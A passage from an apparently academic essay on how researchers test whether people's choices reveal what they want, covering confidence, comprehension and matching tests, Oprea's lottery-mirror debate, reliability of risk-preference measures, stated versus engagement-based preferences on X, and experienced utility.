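If Dana put on a comedy because she had mistaken it for a documentary, a researcher could find out by asking her what she expected to see, even if she never made a conflicting choice. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of test with two others. In one, people report how confident they are in their choices. In the other, researchers look for the same pattern of choice in a task where it has to be an error. When applied to the same gambles, the three tests led to conflicting conclusions about which choices to distrust.

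### Three ways to choose badly

A choice is improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the agent's aims and a perfect ability to optimise would choose differently. The term is broader than "mistake". A shopper who takes the first decent jam she sees may be sensibly saving time, but a perfect optimiser with her tastes might have picked a better one.

Bernheim and colleagues define what can go wrong using a model in which an agent chooses an action *x* from a set *X*. Each action leads to a probability distribution over consequences, *F*(*x*). A function *u* ranks these distributions by how well they serve the agent's aims, so the best action is the one with the highest *u*(*F*(*x*)).

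Bernheim and colleagues call it characterisation failure when the agent is wrong about *X* or *F*, as Lonnie was about what milk would do to him. In judgement failure, the agent ranks the prospects by some standard other than *u*. In optimisation failure, the agent understands the options and has the right standard but may not find or pick the best option, perhaps because she considers only a few of them. An agent who makes any of these errors may still pick the best option by luck.

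Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove judgement failure. Suppose an economist claims that people have too many sugary drinks because they give too little weight to their health. The economist might show that people who care about their health forget about it when they buy a drink, have false beliefs about the risks, or don't realise how illness would affect their lives. But any of these findings would be evidence of characterisation failure rather than judgement failure. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, citing those consequences again can't show that they are wrong.

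This is a good reply to an economist who wants to correct people's values. It is less decisive if we only want to know what someone desires, because people can choose by a standard that isn't their own. Dana might pick a film to suit a colleague's taste. What she watches alone would then be some evidence of her own taste, but not proof, since she may also want to please the colleague.

### Why wrongly excluding a choice is worse

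Bernheim and colleagues use the tests only to decide which choices to exclude from the welfare-relevant domain, the set that an analyst keeps as evidence. They argue that excluding a sound choice is worse than keeping a flawed one, because an analyst can combine several tests and one may catch a flaw that another misses, but no further test restores a sound choice already excluded. They add that evidence of error should meet a high standard of proof because governments may use it to overrule people's choices.

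The point about governments concerns policy, not accuracy. Combining tests helps only if another test catches the flaw. But wrongly excluding choices can also bias what remains. Suppose 100 people each choose what they want between a safe payment and a gamble, and 60 take the payment. If a test wrongly excludes half of the 40 gambles and none of the safe choices, 60 of the remaining 80 choices are safe. The analyst will conclude that 75 percent of people want the safe payment, when 60 percent do.

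### The experiments

Bernheim and colleagues ran seven experiments in which over 4,000 people made more than 74,000 decisions. In the main one, 999 Americans recruited online each completed 20 tasks. A typical task offered $23 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The certain payment was $1 more than the gamble's average in half the tasks and $1 less in the other half. Someone who cared only about averages would therefore take the certain payment half the time, and taking it more often is small-stakes risk aversion.

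Other tasks divided all the chances by five, so the choice was between a 20 percent chance of $23 and a 16 percent chance of $30. If people now choose the safer option less often, they show the common-ratio effect, as in the earlier example with $3,000 and $4,000.

Each gamble also had a riskless counterpart. Where the gamble offered an 80 percent chance of $30, the counterpart paid 0.8 × $30 for certain, and people had to work out the amount. Anyone who took $23 instead had made an error, because 0.8 × $30 is $24.

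### Conflicting verdicts

To test understanding, the researchers had participants fill in a table for each option, showing the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it would pay. Eleven percent of the tables for the gambles contained an error. To test confidence, they asked participants to rate how confident they were in each choice from 0 to 100, and 11 percent of the ratings were below 50.

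| | Took the safe option | Common-ratio effect |
|---|---|---|
| Table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| Table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence 50 or more | 78% | 19 points |
| Confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 points |

If misunderstanding caused the two patterns, they would be stronger among people who filled in the table wrongly, but they are weaker. An analyst who relied on the confidence test would distrust the choices that *lack* the patterns, since people felt unsure about them.

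The matching test supports the opposite conclusion. Participants who had not yet filled in any tables chose the certain payment in 76 percent of the gambles, with a common-ratio effect of 17 points. In the riskless tasks, they chose the corresponding option 64 percent of the time, with an effect of 14 points. Since the patterns are errors in the riskless tasks, an analyst who relied on this test would conclude that they are probably errors in the gambles too.

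### What a check of understanding misses

The riskless tasks have right answers, so they also show how well the check of understanding works. People who filled in the table first got about 106 of every 1,000 riskless choices wrong. They had also filled in the table wrongly for 79 of these, so the check missed 27, or about a quarter. Bernheim and colleagues expect the check to miss more in gambles, where there is more to misunderstand.

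A longer check would not easily solve this. Some people don't care about a gamble's average payment, so a question about the average would wrongly flag them. Other things that matter to people, such as how disappointed they expect to be if they lose, are hard to ask about. Even a perfect check of understanding would not detect someone who knew all the facts but took a shortcut when choosing.

The check also flagged 149 of the 894 correct choices. Bernheim and colleagues are not much concerned, because they think someone who misunderstands a task can choose correctly only by chance. But people with a wrong table chose correctly 65 percent of the time, which is better than tossing a coin. Some of them may have made a small slip in the table and still known which option paid more. An analyst who knows what someone believed can sometimes use a choice instead of discarding it, as Köszegi and Rabin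 did with the woman who misunderstood coins.

### What people mean by low confidence

One reason to ask people how confident they are in their choices is that they may know they chose carelessly even when no observer could tell. To find out what low confidence means, Bernheim and colleagues gave 600 new participants eight possible reasons for it. They illustrated each reason with a story about a man choosing between two social events, then asked participants how well each reason fitted their own choices.

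Four of the reasons suggest that the person suspects a flaw in the decision, such as not having understood the options or having used a doubtful shortcut. For the gambles, one of these was the top reason in 22 percent of cases, and one of the other four was the top reason in 87 percent (the total exceeds 100 because of ties). The most common top reason, in half of all cases, was that the chosen option was risky. A man who takes an 80 percent chance of $30 may be sure that he wants the gamble and still report low confidence because he could end up with nothing. In the riskless tasks, the top reason suggested a flaw in 52 percent of cases, so the same confidence rating can mean different things in different tasks.

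Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who have used such ratings in their research, dispute this interpretation. In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”* (2026), they repeated the survey with 206 people and again found that about half gave risk as their top reason. When asked what they meant by it, 74 percent said that not knowing how much they would get made them unsure which option they preferred, and the rest said only that they didn't know how much they would get. Enke and Graeber also looked at 948 problems from an earlier study in which people had faced the same choice five times. People contradicted themselves more often when the gamble's payoffs were more spread out, which suggests that risk makes choosing harder.

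Some of the original data fit this account less well. In tasks with a guaranteed payment, Bernheim and colleagues estimate that when people chose the gamble, they reported low confidence mainly because of risk in 50 percent of cases, compared with only 26 percent when they chose the payment. If difficulty comparing the options were the whole explanation, we might expect similar figures. But people who immediately dislike a gamble may both refuse it and find the decision easy.

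Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence doesn't reliably identify choices that could be improved, and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had proposed it as a general test for mistakes. They also point out that economists disagree about whether small-stakes risk aversion and the common-ratio effect are mistakes, so a test's not flagging them isn't enough to show that it fails.

Enke and Graeber suggest that many odd choices reflect imperfect information about one's own tastes. For example, two people may be unsure about a gamble for different reasons. One knows exactly how much she dislikes risk but can't do the calculation. The other can do the calculation but isn't sure how much he dislikes risk, so he makes a sensible guess. Enke and Graeber think that she could clearly choose better but that he may not be able to, since nobody with his information could. But if he has a definite desire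 weight and has guessed it wrong, his choice is still an inaccurate measure of what he wants.

### Oprea's mirrors

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) made the matching test prominent. Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 10 boxes contained $25 each and 90 were empty. If the set was a lottery, a computer would open one box at random and pay the participant what was inside. If it was a "mirror", the participant would get the total in all the boxes divided by 100. That is $2.50 for certain, so valuing the mirror at any other amount is an error.

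People valued lotteries with a small chance of winning at more than their average payment, and those with a large chance at less. With losses they did the opposite. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes this fourfold pattern, along with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. Oprea found that the fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion 80 percent as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one also tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

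Oprea concluded that the patterns come largely from shortcuts people use when something is hard to value, and are weak evidence of people's tastes for risk. If so, a woman who would pay $5 for a 10 percent chance of $25 may not particularly like long shots.

### Confused participants

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn described the results on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75 percent of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25 percent, the median valuation of each mirror was at or close to the correct value, while the median valuations of the lotteries followed prospect theory. They also found that 21 percent of participants gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing 10 percent of $25 above 90 percent of $25, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

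Some participants probably mistook the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which can produce the fourfold pattern by itself. Suppose 80 people correctly value 10 percent of $25 at $2.50, and 20 people pick amounts at random between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The overall average is then 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50, which is too high. For 90 percent of $25, the average is $20.50, which is below the correct value of $22.50. The median stays correct or close to it in both cases.

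In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea points out that the effect disappears at the median but not at the mean. Even among participants who made no errors on the questions, average valuations of the mirrors differ from the correct values in the direction of prospect theory. Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. Oprea thinks these errors mostly reflect low effort, since they predict the fourfold pattern and loss aversion about equally well in lotteries and mirrors.

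Oprea also denies having assumed that lotteries and mirrors are equally difficult. Oprea's argument is based on the correlation between them, which is about as strong among people who made no errors. In a shorter *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that careless answering is the kind of behaviour the mirrors were meant to detect.

The two sides therefore agree that some of what people do with lotteries does not express a taste for risk, but disagree about how much. The correlation can't show how much, because the 20 careless people in the example would probably value lotteries carelessly too. That would produce a correlation even if the other 80 valued lotteries exactly as they wished.

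Simple choices avoid part of the problem, because random answers push the results towards an even split rather than the fourfold pattern. Data Colada reports that when Wu offered people such choices, they took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones in lotteries, but not in mirrors. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices in lotteries and mirrors.

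### Matching without the confusion

Bernheim and colleagues could identify confused participants more directly, because their tables showed when someone had described a riskless task as risky. This happened in 12 percent of riskless tasks. In those tasks, people took the "safe" option 71 percent of the time and showed a common-ratio effect of 23 points. In the other riskless tasks, the figures were 53 percent and 4 points, close to the 50 percent and zero expected if people always took the larger payment.

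The researchers also ran a version with a display like Oprea's and a reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk. The patterns almost disappeared from the riskless tasks (53 percent and 2 points) but remained in the gambles (76 percent and 10 points). People still made errors in 27 percent of the riskless tasks, but the errors no longer formed the same patterns.

Matching patterns in the gambles and the riskless tasks would cast doubt on the gambles if people misunderstood both in the same way, used the same shortcuts or made the same calculation errors. The data did not support any of these explanations. For instance, in an experiment with reminders, 82 percent of participants said they had calculated in the riskless tasks, but only 48 percent said they had in the gambles.

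Three other explanations would give no reason to doubt people's choices between gambles. People may mistake riskless tasks for gambles, which is the explanation with the most support. They may knowingly treat a riskless task as a gamble to avoid the arithmetic. Or they may distrust their own arithmetic and prefer a payment they don't have to calculate. When the second of two riskless options paid more, people chose it 93 percent of the time if only the first required a calculation, but 84 percent if only the second did. There was little sign of this preference when the first option paid more.

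These experiments also bear on Oprea's claim that errors on the questions show low effort. If low effort caused the patterns in gambles, people who made no errors should show those patterns less. In the experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people who made no errors showed them slightly more. Oprea found the opposite, but the two results may be compatible because the effect of carelessness depends on how people respond. When careless people state a value, they tend to pick one nearer the middle of the scale, which strengthens the fourfold pattern. When they choose between two options, their choices tend to be closer to an even split, which weakens risk aversion.

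### Wakker's objection

The decision theorist Peter Wakker accepts that people can show the same patterns without risk, but rejects what Oprea infers from this. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025), he argues that risk preferences don't stop being risk preferences because they share properties with other preferences, just as humans don't stop being human because they share most of their genes with other apes. He adds that Kahneman and Tversky never limited the patterns to risk, but derived them from general principles of perception, such as our tendency to notice changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels. On this view, the difficulty of valuing lotteries helps to explain the patterns that prospect theory describes, and isn't an alternative to the theory.

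The disagreement is partly verbal, because Oprea uses "preference" only for rankings that ought to count towards a person's welfare, whereas Wakker uses it for whatever people's choices reveal. Wakker also thinks that the patterns are irrational, and that analysts should remove them to find people's true tastes, as he, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades proposed in 2001. But as with the wish to avoid regret, removing them could hide a real desire, such as a lottery player's enjoyment of the thought of a big win.

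### What a result allows an assessor to conclude

| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The choice is unreliable evidence, unless the assessor can work out what the person believed | The person knew the facts in question, but may have misunderstood something else or taken a shortcut |
| Confidence | The assessor should ask why. Doubt about having understood the options counts against the choice, but knowing that a gamble may lose does not | Very little, since people often hold false beliefs confidently |
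| Matching | The assessor should look for the cause of the known error and check whether it also affects the original choice | People don't make this error in this riskless task, but other errors may affect the original choice |

When tired, Dana would still pass a test of whether she understands her options, because she knows what both films are. If she rates her confidence in her choice of a comedy at 60 out of 100, she may be unsure only about whether it will be funny.

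In a matching test, a researcher could offer her, while she is tired, a choice between $5 and an amount she has to work out from a sum, which comes to $6. If she takes the $5, her choice is improvable, because someone with perfect powers of optimisation would have taken the $6. She may have got the sum wrong because she was tired, or she may have decided that an extra dollar wasn't worth the arithmetic. In the second case she did what she wanted, and she may be doing the same when she puts on a comedy to avoid the effort of a documentary.

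## Testing by stability, agreement and prediction

The tests described so far let a researcher question a single choice, such as Dana's decision to take the $5. Psychologists more often judge a measure as a whole. They check whether it gives the same result when they repeat it (reliability), whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing (convergent validity) and whether it predicts what people do later (predictive validity). They can do this without observing anyone's desire weights.

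The best evidence concerns attitudes to risk. Unlike Dana's desire to learn, willingness to take risks isn't a desire for a particular thing, but researchers have measured it in hundreds of thousands of people, using both their choices and what they say about themselves. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) urge other researchers to test their favourite measures for stability, agreement and prediction, and argue that a long tradition of using choices between gambles is no substitute for these tests.

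### How noise lowers correlations

Psychologists usually assess reliability by testing the same people twice and correlating the results. The correlation is 1 if the second scores increase exactly linearly with the first, and 0 if the two sets of scores have no linear relationship.

In the standard model, each score is the sum of a person's steady score and a random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores between people that comes from their steady scores. If the steady scores on a questionnaire have a variance of 4 and the errors have a variance of 1, its reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. In a group of more similar people, whose steady scores have a variance of only 1, the same questionnaire with the same error variance has a reliability of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. So low reliability may mean that the measure is noisy or that the people are alike.

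Noise also makes two measures seem to agree less than they really do. Random errors widen the spread of each set of scores, but if the errors are unrelated, they add nothing to what the two sets have in common. It follows that

observed correlation = correlation between steady scores × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

For example, if a choice task has a reliability of 0.5 and a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.5 × 0.8) even if the steady scores matched perfectly. If they observe 0.20, the correlation between the steady scores is about 0.20 / 0.63 = 0.32. Noise then explains some of the disagreement, but most of it would remain without noise.

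A steady score can differ from the desire it is meant to measure. If Dana exaggerates her desire to learn by the same amount every time, her steady score includes the exaggeration, and the formula does not remove it.

### Attitudes to risk

For *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. Some were self-ratings, such as how willing people were to take risks with their health. Others were tasks, mostly for real money, such as choosing between lotteries or deciding how far to pump up a simulated balloon that might burst. The rest were reports of actual habits, such as how many cigarettes people smoked a day. Six months later, 109 of the participants completed all the measures again.

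Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 33 long-running surveys with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. They sorted the measures into the same three kinds. They estimated reliability with a model that separates random error from real change over time, whereas the earlier figures are plain correlations between the two sessions.

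| | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of self-ratings | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Reliability of reported habits | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Reliability of tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Agreement among self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Agreement among reported habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Agreement among tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Agreement between self-ratings and tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |

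Self-ratings were more stable than tasks in both studies. The same is true over longer periods. Mata and colleagues estimate that after five years the retest correlation is about 0.5 for self-ratings and 0.2 for choices between lotteries, though the second figure is quite uncertain.

But self-ratings and tasks hardly agree. Across all pairs of measures, Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17. Noise might explain some of the gap between self-ratings and tasks, but their correlation is still far below 1 after we use the formula to correct for it. With the averages from Basel and Berlin, the corrected correlation is 0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46), or about 0.11. With those from the larger study, and taking the observed correlation as 0.1, it is about 0.26.

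These corrections are rough. Frey and colleagues cite earlier advice to use the formula only when both measures have a reliability of at least 0.7, because dividing by a small number magnifies any error. In the second calculation, if the observed correlation is wrong by 0.05, the corrected one is wrong by 0.13. When Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately, the correlations rose, but the tasks remained distinct from all the other measures.

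Other evidence suggests that noise is not the main problem. Bagaïni and colleagues looked at why some pairs of measures agree better than others. Whether both measures concerned the same area of life, such as gambling or driving, explained 11.2 percent of the variation in agreement. Whether they were the same kind of measure explained 7.5 percent, and reliability explained less than 1 percent.

Habits such as smoking are choices, even if researchers learn about them from questionnaires. In Basel and Berlin, reported habits had an average correlation of 0.13 with self-ratings but only 0.03 with the tasks, so the tasks were a poor match for everyday choices. The tasks also matched one another poorly. Their rankings of the participants were almost as inconsistent as random ones. These results therefore don't show that what people say is a better guide than what they do.

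One reason may be that tasks depend on abilities that have little to do with wanting risk. According to Mata and colleagues, older adults appear to seek more risk than younger ones in tasks where people must learn from experience that an attractive option is a bad one. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) found that people with better working memory and numeracy consistently rated themselves as slightly more willing to take risks. Risk-taking in tasks showed no such relation on average, and the results varied widely between tasks.

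### What people draw on when they rate themselves

A question people answer in seconds gives more stable results than a task with real money. In *How people know their risk preference*, Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020) investigated why. They had 3,493 people in Germany rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then asked them what they had been thinking about.

Many people described investments, relationships, driving or their careers. They tended to mention voluntary risks with familiar consequences. Among those who named identifiable risks, 53 percent clearly described risks they had taken, and only 2 percent described risks they had avoided.

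People seem to infer their attitude to risk from their own past choices, much as an observer would. Morais, in *How People Know Their Risk Preferences*, points out the irony that the revealed-preference approach is now also used in research on stated preferences. But people know things about their choices that an observer doesn't. An observer may not know, for example, whether a man who quits his job without having another is glad to take the risk or desperate to get away from his boss.

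But people's memories are selective. Respondents mentioned surgery 116 times and smoking only 7 times, perhaps because the harm from smoking builds up slowly. So someone who smokes heavily but avoids climbing ladders might sincerely call himself cautious.

Arslan and colleagues also asked outsiders to read the explanations and guess the ratings. The guesses correlated at 0.27 with the actual ratings, which the researchers take as a sign that the ratings rest on meaningful evidence. However, respondents wrote their explanations after rating themselves, so they may have picked memories that fitted the rating. Similarly, people in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing faces they had rejected.

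Reports from acquaintances are a better check. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on impulsivity in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with other people's descriptions of them, compared with about 0.1 for tasks. Acquaintances have less reason to flatter the person, though they may be repeating what the person has told them.

### Stable and shared errors

Two questionnaires can give stable results and agree with each other because they share a bias. For example, half of the variance in each might come from what people desire, 30 percent from their self-image and 20 percent from random error. If self-image is as steady as desire and unrelated to it, each questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the correlation between them is also 0.8. Correcting this correlation for random error gives 0.8 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 1, which looks like perfect agreement about desire.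 But the correlation between each questionnaire and desire is only √0.5, or about 0.71.

Records of choices can share a bias too. Suppose Dana chooses comedies because she is tired whenever she watches something. If she used two streaming services, both would record a preference for comedies, this month and next. A measure can also be unstable because the desire itself has changed. If a climber gives up climbing when his daughter is born, an accurate measure of his desire for danger may have to change.

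These correlations also compare people with one another, so they can be high even when reports misrank one person's desires. Suppose four people all want amusement with weight 2.5 and want to learn with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each exaggerates the desire to learn by 1, so they report 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their reports correlate perfectly with their actual desires to learn, but the second person now wrongly appears to want learning more than amusement.

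The evidence on risk is even less informative about reflective preferences. Most of the self-ratings were quick answers to general questions, and nobody asked the respondents to think over their past or reconsider their answers. The evidence shows that quick self-descriptions are steadier than choices in laboratory tasks, but considered judgements might do better or worse than either.

### Reported and inferred weights

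A more direct test is to ask people how much different things matter to them and compare their answers with weights inferred from their choices. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, did this in a study of whether AI systems can learn people's moral views from their choices. In each session, participants decided which patient should receive a kidney in each of 60 imaginary pairs. The patients differed in eight features, such as how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them and how long they had been waiting.

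The researchers analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. When the same pair came up again, participants changed their answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and did so more often when the choice was hard. Depending on the model, models trained on people's choices had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable answers.

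Participants who completed all five sessions also scored and ranked the features by how much they had influenced their decisions. The researchers compared these answers with each feature's importance in a model of the person's choices. Contrary to what we might expect, the scores matched the model less closely for people who chose consistently than for the others, though the difference was only just statistically significant. Keswani and colleagues think the consistent choosers relied on a few features but reported that more mattered. The groups showed no clear difference in how closely their rankings matched the model.

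For example, a woman might score years of life at 3, and children and waiting time at 2 each, or about 43, 29 and 29 percent of the total. A model of her choices might instead give 80, 10 and 10 percent. The order is the same, but the sizes are very different.

It isn't obvious which sizes are right. She may be exaggerating the influence of children and waiting time because she thinks a fair person would consider them. Or she may really use them, but only when two patients would gain about the same number of years. If few of the pairs she saw were that close, the model would underestimate how much she cares about children and waiting time. A researcher could check by showing her more pairs in which both patients would gain the same number of years.

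Even a perfect match would not show what participants desired, because the researchers asked them who should get the kidney. People may want something different from what they think they should do, as Huck did.

### Predicting risky conduct

Mata and colleagues found few studies that compared measures of risk attitudes by how well they predict real outcomes. In those studies, people's reports about themselves and one another predicted outcomes such as teenage pregnancy, drug use and financial security, and there was no sign that tasks predicted such outcomes better.

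General self-ratings may also predict less than they seem to. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they did various risky things. General willingness to take risks was related to the answers on its own, but it added little once the researchers accounted for impulsivity, thrill-seeking and several other traits. Willingness to take health risks and social risks still helped to predict the answers, and impulsivity was the strongest predictor.

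Impulsivity is a tendency to act without thinking ahead, so it concerns how people turn desires into actions more than what they desire. A measure of it can therefore predict conduct well without revealing what anyone wants. However, participants answered all the questions in a single survey, so the study shows how their answers correlate but not whether any of them predicts later conduct.

### Hypothetical choices and real ones

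Researchers can also ask people what they would choose. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described options, such as vaccination at a local surgery after a long wait or at a distant centre straight away. The researchers then use a statistical model, such as the logit model, to infer how much each feature matters to people. *Location, location, location*, a study of how to deliver COVID-19 vaccines in the UK, cites research in which such experiments accurately predicted people's medical treatment and vaccination.

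Accuracy can be misleading when most people make the same choice. If 90 people out of 100 get vaccinated, a researcher who predicts that everyone will is right 90 percent of the time but identifies none of the people who refuse. To learn whether hypothetical choices reveal who wants the vaccine, we also need to know how many of the refusals they predicted.

Another problem is hypothetical bias, a systematic difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice has real consequences. How much it matters depends on whether it inflates all answers in the same proportion. A woman who says she would pay £30 for a concert and £15 for a film, but actually pays £20 and £10, has exaggerated both amounts by half. Her answers still correctly show that she will pay twice as much for the concert. If she exaggerates only the concert, because it sounds more cultivated,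 she says £30 and £10, and we wrongly conclude that she would pay three times as much.

When people don't do what they said they would, their answer may still have been accurate. The employees who planned to save more and then didn't may have overstated how much they wanted to save, or they may have wanted to save as much as they said but kept putting off the paperwork.

### What users engage with and what they say they want

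Social media companies rely heavily on choices to work out what people want. In early 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets mainly by predicting whether a user would engage with them, such as by replying, sharing or lingering. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this ranking with what 806 users said they wanted. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw all of these in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

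Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political tweets. The algorithm also selected tweets that expressed more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm ranks their tweets.

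Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets by the users' answers. The top ten were less angry and partisan, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The users' stated preferences were therefore not especially high-minded, which makes it less likely that users were only trying to look good.

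A reply shows only what someone prefers to do once a tweet is in front of them, so these users' replies need not conflict with what they want. Suppose a woman gives weight −3 to seeing an insulting tweet and ignoring it, −1 to seeing it and arguing back, and 0 to not seeing it at all. She argues back every time, because −1 is better than −3, but she would rather not see such tweets. Her replies are accurate evidence of how she prefers to respond, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence that she wants to see the tweets, because she never had that choice.

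Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found some support for this explanation. They asked 715 American users of X about their values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts the algorithm favoured correlated at −0.15 with those values.

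The correlation with stated values also varied by type of engagement. Among Democrats and Republicans, it ranged from 0.22 to 0.41 for likes and reposts, but for replies it was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so if people reply to posts they dislike, X may show them more posts like those. The evidence on replies is thin, because the study had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and few of these were replies. But it suggests that some choices match what people say much better than others. Following an account is closer to choosing what to see, whereas a reply may be a reaction to something unwelcome.

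### Whether prediction favours choices

Judging a measure of desire by how well it predicts what people do, as an economist might, can favour choices unfairly. Suppose we want to predict what Dana will watch on tired evenings next month. Her past choices suggest comedies, and her Sunday judgement suggests documentaries. In the earlier logit model, she picks comedies on 62 percent of those evenings, so her past choices give the better prediction. They do so because the same tiredness affects both old and new choices, even though she wants learning more than amusement.

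Her Sunday judgement is the better predictor on rested evenings, when she picks documentaries 73 percent of the time. So whether choice or considered judgement predicts better depends on which evenings we try to predict.

The advantage comes from the resemblance between the measure and the conduct we want to predict, not from using choices as such. Laboratory tasks consist of choices, but they seem to predict everyday risk-taking no better than self-ratings do. Self-ratings can also benefit from resemblance, since people base them partly on their past conduct, and in some studies researchers measure the conduct itself with another questionnaire.

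A defender of choice could reply that desires are supposed to explain actions, so a measure that predicted no actions would be a poor measure of desire. That is true on any theory that ties desire to motivation. But it is a reason to test a measure against actions in many different conditions, not just against more actions in the same conditions.

Researchers could also test whether reports improve predictions that already use past choices. If a researcher knows only what Dana watches on tired evenings, her Sunday judgement would help to predict what she watches when rested. The judgement would then contain information that the record lacks, even if the record alone predicts her choices better on most evenings of the year.

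## Testing against satisfaction, response times and brain activity

Dana's evening choices and her Sunday judgement each predict best in conditions like those in which she made them, so prediction alone can't settle which is closer to her desires. Other evidence might settle it, such as whether she enjoys one kind of film more, pays someone to keep the comedies out of reach, chooses one kind faster, or has a stronger brain response to it. Each of these is connected with desire, but only under assumptions that can fail.

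### Whether people enjoy what they choose

In 1997 Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two things that economists had called utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, and experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels when it happens. Researchers measure experienced utility by asking people how they feel from moment to moment and adding up the answers over time.

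A researcher could do this with Dana by picking her film at random each evening for a month and having her rate her pleasure every few minutes. The choice has to be random because otherwise she would watch documentaries only when she was in the mood for them. If she enjoyed documentaries more, that would suggest her usual choices misrepresent what she wants. The test assumes that people get more enjoyment from what they want more.

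Which film gives more satisfaction can depend on when the researcher stops counting. Suppose Dana rates a 90-minute comedy at 6 throughout and a 90-minute documentary at 4. Multiplying ratings by minutes gives the comedy 540 and the documentary 360. But if the documentary also leads her to spend 100 minutes that week happily talking about glaciers, at a rating of 3, its total rises to 660. Tiredness may also make her enjoy a documentary less, and her evening ratings would then have the same bias as her choices.

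Choices don't always follow experienced utility, even when people have already experienced the options. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. The longer trial contained more pain, yet 69 percent chose to repeat it, apparently because they remembered it as less unpleasant. Thinking it over would not have helped them much, since they would have relied on the same memories.

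### Wanting more than happiness

People may also want things other than pleasant feelings. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people about pairs of imaginary options. The participants were patients in a Denver waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell. One pair compared a job that paid $80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep with a job that paid $140,000 and allowed 6. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied.

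The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average. When they disagreed, it was often in the same direction. In Denver, 12 percent of participants would take the better-paid job although they expected to be happier with more sleep, and only 1 percent would do the reverse. The students also considered whether to follow a passion or a more practical career. Among those who expected one path to make them happier, 35 percent would choose the practical career despite expecting to be happier following their passion, and 3 percent would do the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, the answers disagreed only 5 percent of the time.

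Few of the students thought these choices were mistakes, as they would be if people wanted only happiness. When the researchers asked about any choices that conflicted with what students expected to make them happier, 7 percent said they had made a mistake and 23 percent said they would regret the choice. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status all helped explain what people would choose, even after the researchers accounted for expected happiness.

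The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues interpret similar results differently. They think people give too much weight to things they can count, such as money, and too little to how they expect to feel. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the opposite possibility, that the choices are sound and scientists have misinterpreted what people want. The students' own answers support the second view, though someone making the mistake Hsee describes might not recognise it.

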